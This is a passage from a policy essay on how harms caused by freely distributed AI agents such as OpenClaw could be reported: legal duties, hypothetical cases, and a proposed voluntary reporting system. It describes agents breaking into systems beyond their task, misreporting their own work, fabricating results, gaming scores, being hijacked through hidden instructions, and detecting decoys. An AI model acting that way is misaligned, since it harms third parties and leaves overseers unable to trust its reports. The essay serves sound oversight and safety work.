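| Report goes to | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
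| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate rule | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |

Someone who downloads an open-weight frontier model and retrains it slightly doesn't become a frontier developer in California, because that status requires using the full 10²⁶ calculations oneself. The original developer keeps its duty but may know little about the altered copy. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memorandum in which New York's governor foresaw this problem. She described an agreement under which a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an outsider could state the limits of what it knew.

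### If somebody dies

Suppose the firm runs an alarm service for frail people instead of a campsite. The agent's break-in disables the service for an hour, and a woman who has fallen at home can't call for help and dies.

Article 73's ten-day limit for reporting deaths still doesn't apply, because the man's agent is a personal assistant and a fatal outcome does not make it a high-risk system.

Anthropic, the model's provider, would probably have to report the death to the AI Office, within ten days under the code of practice, because a death is a serious incident even if the model led to it only indirectly. In California, its duty to report depends on whether this was a "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define. The man never asked for a break-in and didn't know about it, which suggests that the agent was out of control. But the agent was pursuing the task he had set, and a developer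 could argue that it had merely chosen a bad method. If the incident qualifies, Anthropic would have 15 days to report it in California and, from January, 72 hours in New York.

Each of these deadlines starts only when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic could find the break-in if it searched its traffic, but the death would not appear there. If the man ran an open-weight model at home, the developer would learn of the death only if someone told it or the press reported it. None of these laws requires the man to tell anyone. The police would presumably investigate the death, but they might never connect a failed alarm service with an AI agent in another town.

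### An exploited flaw in OpenClaw

Now suppose that a criminal took over the man's agent and used it to target the campsite. ClawJacked, a flaw in OpenClaw that let a malicious website control a visitor's agent, would have made this possible. AI laws would apply as they did in the original case, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, adds another duty.

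Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company that sells a product containing OpenClaw in the EU would be a manufacturer.

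The OpenClaw Foundation is more likely to count as a steward. The Act defines a steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Under Article 24, stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report actively exploited flaws, to the extent that they are involved in developing the software. They have to report a severe security incident only if it affects systems they provide for development, such as a server that builds new versions. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules.

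The foundation's duty to report may not have begun. Article 14 took effect early, but Article 24, which extends it to stewards, does not apply until 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act. On a literal reading, the foundation could wait until then. A hobbyist who maintains a fork non-commercially will have no duty even after that date, because a steward must be an organisation.

The Act also defines active exploitation narrowly, requiring reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the permission of the system's owner. A fault that makes OpenClaw forget an instruction, as in Yue's case, would not be reportable on this ground, even if it emptied many mailboxes. In the original case, the company behind the campsite's booking software might have to report the weakness in its product, but it isn't clear that an agent trying to book a holiday is a malicious actor.

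### The firm that suffered the break-in

In all three versions, the victim has the clearest duty to report. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that loses control of personal data must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European Commission has proposed changes to this law, but White & Case notes that they are still being negotiated and are not yet in force.

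The campsite's report would describe a stolen guest list and perhaps the internet address the intruder used. The authority would file it as a data breach, probably without learning that an agent was responsible.

| | Private operator | OpenClaw Foundation | Model provider | Firm broken into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in only | No duty | No duty | Probably none | 72 hours, if people's data is at risk |
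| Break-in leads to a death | No duty | No duty | Probably 10 days in the EU; possibly 15 days in California and, from 2027, 72 hours in New York | 72 hours, if people's data is at risk |
| Criminal exploits a flaw in OpenClaw | No duty | 24 hours for the first warning, perhaps only from December 2027 | Probably none | 72 hours, if people's data is at risk |

The man is the only one with the full log, and he has no duty to report in any of the three cases.

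### Official warnings without a vendor's report

Authorities have warned about OpenClaw anyway. The OECD's monitor records official warnings and security guidelines in China about the program's default configuration, which could let attackers steal information or take control of a machine. According to another OECD entry, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority urged organisations to keep OpenClaw away from sensitive systems and introduce stronger controls.

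Neither entry explains how the authorities learned of the problems. The most likely source is published security research, and ThaiCERT's February warning openly relayed such findings. An authority can also scan its own country's networks without receiving a complaint.

These warnings show that a government can act without a vendor, at least on security. They reached the public far faster than a new reporting law could have. But, like the scans, they cover software weaknesses, not incidents such as Yue's.

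### Where members of the public can report

California already lets members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents through a portal linked from the state Office of Emergency Services' page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York must set up something similar.

The portal is of little use for most harms from agents, because the public's reports must meet the same definition as a developer's. A reporter has to give the date, a short description and the reasons why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The bookkeeper's client could supply the first two. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's yearly summary, due from January 2027, will cover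 only incidents it has reviewed, so the public could remain unaware of a a citizen's report that the office never reviewed.

DWT describes both state channels as likely targets of President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act will let anyone voluntarily report a flaw, a security incident or a near miss involving a software product to a national emergency team or ENISA. Like the duties of stewards, it applies from December 2027. It won't help victims who can't name the product.

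### Whether to widen the duties

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports and reports from citizens. Sidhu and colleagues add that Dixon and Frase later argued for mandatory reporting of near misses and of all incidents, whatever their severity.

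The best argument for such a broad scope is that some harms look trivial one at a time. Nobody would pass a law over one lost place on a waiting list, but ten thousand would show that agents routinely interfere with other people's bookings. A threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars excludes all of these cases, however many there are. Sidhu and colleagues weigh this against the burden on reporters and authorities, especially if officials have to read each report.

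Open-source developers also object that volunteers can't report what they can't see. The Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python programming language, raised a related concern in 2023, while the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act. It warned that the draft could make the foundation financially liable for products containing Python code, though it earned nothing from them. The final Act created a category with lighter obligations, called steward.

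The objection is convincing for harms that happen on an operator's machine. If the law required the OpenClaw Foundation to report every deleted mailbox, the foundation would have to collect data on how people use the program, and many users chose it because it doesn't collect that data. The objection is weaker for problems the foundation does see, such as complaints on GitHub and malicious skills on ClawHub. Reporting those would take some work but wouldn't require monitoring users.

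Moving the duty to private operators would place it on the people who have the logs. But they would have to report themselves, and an authority could rarely tell who had failed to report. Even hospitals, which are easy to find and inspect, have responded unevenly to a legal duty to report drug reactions. A duty on businesses that run agents is more realistic, since they have records, staff and something to lose.

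Any wider law would also need to define which software it covers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest thresholds based on training costs or on a system's effect, measured for example by its number of users. Neither works well for a harness, which involves no training and whose users nobody can count. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, after considering the views of the open-source community and others. But its review concerns who counts as a frontier developer, and lowering the training threshold would cover more model companies but not OpenClaw.

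## A reporting system for freely distributed agents, step by step

Nobody has to wait for a wider law before collecting reports about agents like OpenClaw. Researchers have published proposals for most parts of a voluntary system, though usually with a company's product in mind. Adapted to free software, the parts would fit together roughly like this:

1. A neutral organisation, the receiver, takes reports about any agent from anyone.
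2. The person reporting fills in a short form.
3. The harness adds its own version, the model and the installed skills.
4. The operator keeps logs and may share the relevant part.
5. The receiver's staff merge reports of the same event.
6. A reviewer looks for the cause.
7. An analyst tests whether similar reports form a signal.
8. The receiver notifies whoever can fix the problem.

Suppose the bookkeeper's invoice skill treats every invoice older than thirty days as unpaid, and 5,000 installations use it. On 2% of them, the agent threatens a client who has already paid, so 100 people receive a threat. If 6% of these cases are reported, which is the typical rate for drug side effects, there will be six reports.

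### One receiver instead of three channels

At present, those six reports would go to different places. Users complain on Reddit and GitHub, where *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* found its cases, and ClawHub also takes reports about skills. If each of these three channels received two reports and it took three to start an investigation, nobody would investigate. A receiver that pooled the reports would have all six, which is enough to start one.

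Real reports would rarely divide so evenly. If people chose among the three channels at random, there would be about a 30% chance that no channel received three reports, compared with 6% for the pooled receiver. Even 30% is optimistic, because it requires somebody on each channel to be counting similar complaints. The receiver couldn't rely on everyone to report to it directly, so its staff would also have to collect reports from GitHub and Reddit.

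Dai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of organisation that could run a reporting system: the AI system's operator, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, and an outside body. The OpenClaw Foundation knows the code best, but it would be judging complaints about its own software. The invoice skill might also be running under another harness, such as ZeroClaw, and an outside body could compare reports about both harnesses.

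The receiver would also have to choose its purpose. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven dimensions of institutional design, starting with the policy goal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that confidential reporting, as in aviation, would make companies less reluctant to report, but that holding anyone accountable will probably require government. A voluntary receiver should choose confidentiality, because operators who fear a lawsuit won't report to it otherwise. But it then couldn't help the bookkeeper's client get an apology or compensation.

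### What the form should ask

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 reporting items for the OECD, chosen from 88 in four existing schemes. Anyone may report, including people who were harmed but never used the AI system. Seven items are compulsory, and none of them identifies the product. The system's name and version share one optional text box, so a report that named "OpenClaw" without a version, or named no product at all, would still be complete.

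The framework allows others to adjust the list, including by making more items compulsory. A form for agents could make these changes:

| Item | In the OECD framework | In a form for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Compulsory | Compulsory, but without the title |
| Who is reporting | Compulsory | A way to reply, which may be anonymous |
| Date | Optional | Compulsory, with the time if known |
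| How the AI system is related to the incident | Compulsory | Optional, with "don't know" as an answer |
| Supporting material | Compulsory | Optional |
| Severity and type of harm | Compulsory | Assigned by the receiver's staff |
| Harness and version | One optional box for the AI system's name and version | Separate box, filled in by the harness |
| Model and version | Same box | Separate box, filled in by the harness |
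| Skills and versions | No separate item | List, filled in by the harness |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | Optional | Optional |

The bookkeeper's client could complete this form in a few minutes. She has the email and its date, and she doesn't have to decide whether an AI system was a "direct cause" or a "contributing factor".

The bookkeeper shouldn't have to look up version numbers either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that many software packages ask users to volunteer diagnostic information, and suggests that agent developers do the same. A single command in OpenClaw could write the versions and skills to a file for the operator to check and attach. This would help a lot in the invoice case, because if only half the reports named the skill, the chance of getting three that did would drop from 94% to 58%.

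### Identifying the software and the copy

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID with two parts. The first is an identifier, a unique string for one instance of an AI system (roughly one conversation or run). The second is a set of attributes, such as a link to the system's documentation or to earlier incidents. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to look up that plane's maintenance history.

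For the invoice skill, the most useful attributes would be the harness version, the model and a digital fingerprint of each skill's files. A skill's name isn't enough, because copies can circulate under many names. The receiver also couldn't assume the registry had flagged the skill. *After the Party* (2026) found that users leave little feedback on OpenClaw skills and that individual scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills they should have flagged.

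The identifier matters most to outsiders. If the agent's emails carried one in the hidden header, the client could forward the threat to the receiver without knowing what an agent is. A random identifier wouldn't reveal the bookkeeper's name, but the receiver could still use it to match the client's report with one from the bookkeeper's copy of the agent. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, such as by contacting people or moving money.

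An ID is only useful if people can trust it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent much of this when a company runs the agent and signs for it. For an operator at home, who has no such company, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections, but they leave the details to future work. They also warn that a stolen ID could lead to false accusations, so investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive.

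Anyone who runs a fork can remove the code that sends the ID. Services could limit how many requests they accept from agents without one, though Chan and colleagues would still let those agents in. But a service would first have to recognise that it is dealing with an agent, which is difficult when the agent uses its operator's account. Identifiers would therefore do little against someone as secretive as MJ Rathbun's operator. They would be more useful for people like the bookkeeper, who isn't trying to hide and doesn't know which version she is running.

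### The logs an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of evidence. Activity logs record the timestamped inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the harness. System documentation describes the software and what changed between versions. Tool information covers the programs and accounts the agent used, what they allowed it to do and any errors they returned.

In the invoice case, the skill's text would show the thirty-day rule. The log of what the agent read would show whether the ledger recorded the payment. If the ledger did, the model's input would show whether the harness passed that line to the model or cut it. The model's reasoning text might show that it identified the payment and followed the skill anyway, although such text can be unreliable.

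They recommend that developers and deployers include versions and a redacted log in the report, and keep the complete log for investigators who ask for it. They cite Anthropic's default of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days. The operator of a freely distributed agent would have to keep the log herself. OpenClaw could, for example, keep it for 90 days and preserve the relevant part for longer once she started a report. But a longer log also exposes more data to theft, and malware has already stolen OpenClaw's memory files from infected machines.

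The services that an agent uses may have a second copy of the evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that tool providers have their own strong reasons to log agents' activity, such as preventing abuse. The bookkeeper's email provider would probably still have the threat after she deleted the agent, but it would have no record of what the model read before writing the threat.

### From six reports to a warning

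The six reports might describe only five threats if a client and an operator both reported the same one. The receiver could give each harmful event a number and group events with the same suspected cause under one problem. This would also settle how this database counts recurring failures, a question Sidhu and colleagues leave open. The invoice skill would be one problem with five known events.

A reviewer could then install the skill, give it an invented ledger with a paid invoice that is 31 days old, and see what the agent sends. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into the design of the system, the context in which it ran, and "cognitive errors", which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly and don't imply a humanlike mind. The skill's bad rule belongs to the context. If the model ignored a payment recorded in the ledger, that would be a cognitive error,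 and a harness that let a threatening email go out without approval would be a flaw in the system's design. Looking for all three would give the receiver other parties to contact if the skill's author doesn't reply.

If the test reproduced the fault, three reports would be enough. Statistics matter more for faults that appear only occasionally, such as an instruction lost when a mailbox is very full. For these, the analyst would run a disproportionality analysis on each version's reports.

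The first notice would go to the skill's author and to ClawHub, which could warn new users or block the skill. To reach the 5,000 copies already installed, the receiver could publish a list of faulty skills and their fingerprints, which OpenClaw would download every day and compare with the skills on its own machine. The receiver wouldn't need to know who the operators were. OpenClaw should probably warn operators and let them decide whether to disable the skill, because anyone who gained control of a list that disabled skills could switch off software on thousands of machines. Operators who saw the warning could look through their sent mail, find some of the 95 threats that nobody had reported, and apologise.

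Some problems would need an authority, and Bommasani and colleagues note that existing regulators may already have the power to deal with risks that a reporting system uncovers. A data protection authority, for example, might act on a skill that leaked customer records. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, say that no operational criteria exist for deciding when a problem should go beyond one country, and propose a common set. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also leaves open which organisations should respond when the agent runs on a private computer.

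### Volunteers who share their logs

A receiver could learn more by following a group of volunteers whose copies log their activity automatically. If 500 of the 5,000 installations with the invoice skill took part, about ten would send a wrongful threat. That is more cases than the six reports from everybody, and the receiver would know how many installations they came from.

Finding no harm in a group of 500 installations would also be informative. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that all 500 escape it is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/500, or 0.6%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after no events in n cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding no harm wouldn't prove that the skill is safe, since 0.6% of 5,000 installations would still be 30 threats.

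The calculation requires all 500 volunteers to use the skill. If only 1% of OpenClaw's operators used it, 500 volunteers recruited from all operators would include about five users of the skill, and the receiver would need 50,000 volunteers to get 500. Recruiting operators who use a particular skill would be more practical once a few reports had raised suspicion about it. The calculation also requires the logs to reveal the harm. A wrongful threat looks like normal work until the client objects, and if the logs revealed only half of such cases, the limit would rise from 0.6% to 1.2%.

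Programmers already share logs on a fairly large scale. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code projects whose developers had installed a logging tool. The tool works with eight coding agents, but not OpenClaw, and records commands, results and, for some agents, the use of skills.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined an earlier part of that collection with chat histories that other developers had published, for a total of 20,574 sessions. It identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. Only 11 of these involved damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. At that rate, 500 sessions would have about a three in four chance of containing none, so a small group can measure common nuisances but will usually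 miss such rare damage.

Volunteers also differ from other users. Baumann and colleagues describe theirs as early adopters, and *AgentLogs* (2026) argues that the need to save each log alongside finished code biases the Baumann sample toward successes. Baumann and colleagues calculated that recorded sessions averaged 73.2 out of 100 for success, but that the true average would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and would have scored zero. A receiver could reduce this bias by sending volunteers a short weekly question, as the researchers who followed Loop users did, and by contacting anyone who stopped responding.

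Privacy is a harder problem for a mailbox than for public code, because the bookkeeper can consent to sharing her own messages but not her clients'. TraceLab, another collection, removes prompts, tool inputs and the agent's output before release, according to *AgentLogs*. That would protect the clients, but it would also remove the threatening email. It might be better for software on the bookkeeper's machine to count the replies that dispute a payment and send the receiver only the count. A researcher would have to ask to read any of the emails.

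### Agents that draft their own reports

An agent could also prepare the report. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests collecting reports from agents about incidents they cause or come across, including those involving other people's agents. If the client had an assistant that read her mail, it could offer to report the threat. Such reports would be especially useful for locally run agents, which no intermediary can monitor.

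There is some evidence that agents disclose their own misbehaviour. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which research agents found ways to game their scoring. In two, the agents' notes or final messages mentioned the exploit before the operator discovered it in the scores. The paper describes reading the notes as a low-effort way to detect exploits. Four incidents is a very small sample, and the other two show that a clean report doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

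Larger samples are less encouraging. Tang and colleagues found that 22.6% of their episodes involved an agent misreporting its own work, usually by claiming success too early. This share grew over time, even as episodes of all kinds became less frequent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed without a clear error message, the agent made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut this rate roughly tenfold and made the agent leave a standard marker that simple software could find. When the tool's response did state the failure, agents reported it honestly.

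This suggests that the harness should supply the versions, times and commands from its own records, and the model should write only the description, with a fixed option for "failed or uncertain". The operator should approve the report before it goes out.

Even an honest agent can't report an error that nothing in its input reveals. The bookkeeper's agent would have classified its threat as correct under the skill's rule. The natural time to draft a report is when the client replies that she paid weeks ago, and the harness could watch for such replies. Watching for replies would also have worked for Summer Yue, because her repeated commands to stop were in the record even if her original instruction had dropped out of the model's context.

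### Decoys for agents that nobody reports

Malicious operators won't report their own agents, but researchers can set up decoys to attract those agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a server that looks vulnerable and records every visitor. Its files and messages contain hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. The researchers also time the replies, on the assumption that ordinary programs can't answer humanlike questions and people can't answer as fast as a language model.

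*Say Shibboleth* (2026) goes further and tries to identify the model and harness behind an attacking agent. Such fingerprints could partly replace the identifiers that operators remove. The paper also reports that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist hidden instructions, which weakens the older method. Agents can learn to avoid decoys too. In one test it cites, an attack agent identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and 19% otherwise.

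Decoys would be most useful against campaigns like the one in Taiwan, because attackers scan many machines and some of those scans will reach a decoy. Decoys can give early warning of a new harness or method, but a visit to a decoy harms no one, and the number of visits depends on where researchers place the decoys. Decoys would rarely catch accidents. Andrew Bird's agent had no reason to visit a fake gym, and the bookkeeper's agent writes only to her own clients.

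### Language models as reviewers

Language models can take over some of the time-consuming work of reading reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) already uses one to assess entries in incident databases. Tang and colleagues offer the best evidence on how such a reviewer performs with agent logs. Their model first picked out 29,896 apparent failures, then made a second pass to check whether the quoted evidence supported each claim, and rejected 46% of them. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine, so the second pass was well worth doing.

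The model was less reliable at explaining the failures. Its answers matched the experts' final judgement on cause in 72% of cases and on severity in 64%. Two experts working separately agreed on cause only 65% of the time and on severity 71%, so these judgements are difficult for experts too. In 27% of episodes, the model could not determine the cause from the conversation, and a better reviewer would not help if the log lacked the necessary information.

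Drug safety research has produced similar results. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) used four language-model agents to help judge whether drugs had caused the harms in 215 reports to the FDA. The agents looked up research and drug labels, then gathered arguments for and against a link. The final classification, from "doubtful" to "definite", matched the experts' in 79.4% of drug-harm pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. Agreement was weaker on whether something other than the drug could explain the harm, with a kappa of 0.269.

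These figures describe assisted rather than automatic review, because a junior assessor read the agents' arguments and gave the scores. A junior assessor had also prepared the experts' scores for a senior colleague to check. If the same person did both, some of the agreement may reflect that person's habits. The results from Lopez and colleagues are therefore a reason to let models prepare the evidence, but not to let them decide alone who is at fault.

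A receiver could use language models to find missing details, suggest duplicates and group similar reports, and have people decide on causes and notices. A report is text from a stranger and could contain hidden instructions, so the model that reads it should not be able to send messages or see other people's logs. Ezell and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, which let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private information.

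### False reports and the cost of checking them

With a threshold of three, a rival skill author could make a good skill look suspicious by filing three false reports. Someone with an agent could file thousands, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers might do this to distract regulators from real incidents. The paper suggests tying reports to a verified identity or to a credential showing that the sender is a person. Either requirement would discourage some honest operators from reporting, especially those whose agents had harmed someone.

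The receiver can avoid some of this conflict by testing a skill after three reports and never publishing a warning based on the reports alone. If staff can reproduce the fault, it doesn't matter who sent the report. If they can't, they could give more weight to reports with logs or a known contact, though an agent can forge a log too. The receiver would also need to limit how many reports it accepts from one source.

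Checking reports costs money, even when the reports are honest. If 1,000 arrived each month and each took half an hour to check, that would be 500 hours of work a month, enough for three or four full-time staff, before anyone investigated a difficult case or ran a volunteer group. The OpenClaw Foundation gives its software away, so it has no sales to tax. Governments could pay, as Britain's does for the Loss of Control Observatory. Model providers could also pay, since they earn money from many of the agents' requests, but they would then be funding complaints about their own models. Long-term grants from several providers, with no right for them to approve what the receiver publishes, would reduce the pressure on the receiver but not remove it.

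Funders may want evidence before they pay for a reporting system. *A pragmatic classification framework* argues that current reporting rules are too narrow to produce enough data, and that useful analysis of news-based databases could persuade governments to build a broader system. A small receiver for OpenClaw could support the case for broader reporting more directly if it found a few faults that the maintainers then fixed.

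### What could start now

Work on several parts of the system could start without anyone's permission. A university group or the AI Incident Database could pool complaints from GitHub and Reddit and merge duplicates. Because OpenClaw is open source, any programmer could publish a skill that lists the installed versions and prepares a report. The foundation could build the same function into the program and add fingerprints to ClawHub's listings. A few hundred volunteers would be enough for a first trial of one popular skill, but the researchers would first have to settle how to protect other people's messages.

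Identifiers that outsiders can use need much wider agreement. The bookkeeper's client benefits only if OpenClaw attaches an ID, the email service preserves it and the receiver can read it. Booking sites and other services would have to accept the same format from rival agents. Model providers would also have to publish comparable figures on how much each harness is used, and they may consider those figures commercially sensitive.

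Competition may also discourage projects from adding a good reporting button. The first harness to have one will probably collect the most reports, and journalists may conclude that it is the most dangerous. Rival projects could avoid this by introducing the button at the same time, and the receiver could refuse to publish rankings based on raw counts. The projects could start with something easier, such as agreeing on where a report lists the harness, model and skills. That would take each project very little work and wouldn't require any of them to disclose a fault.
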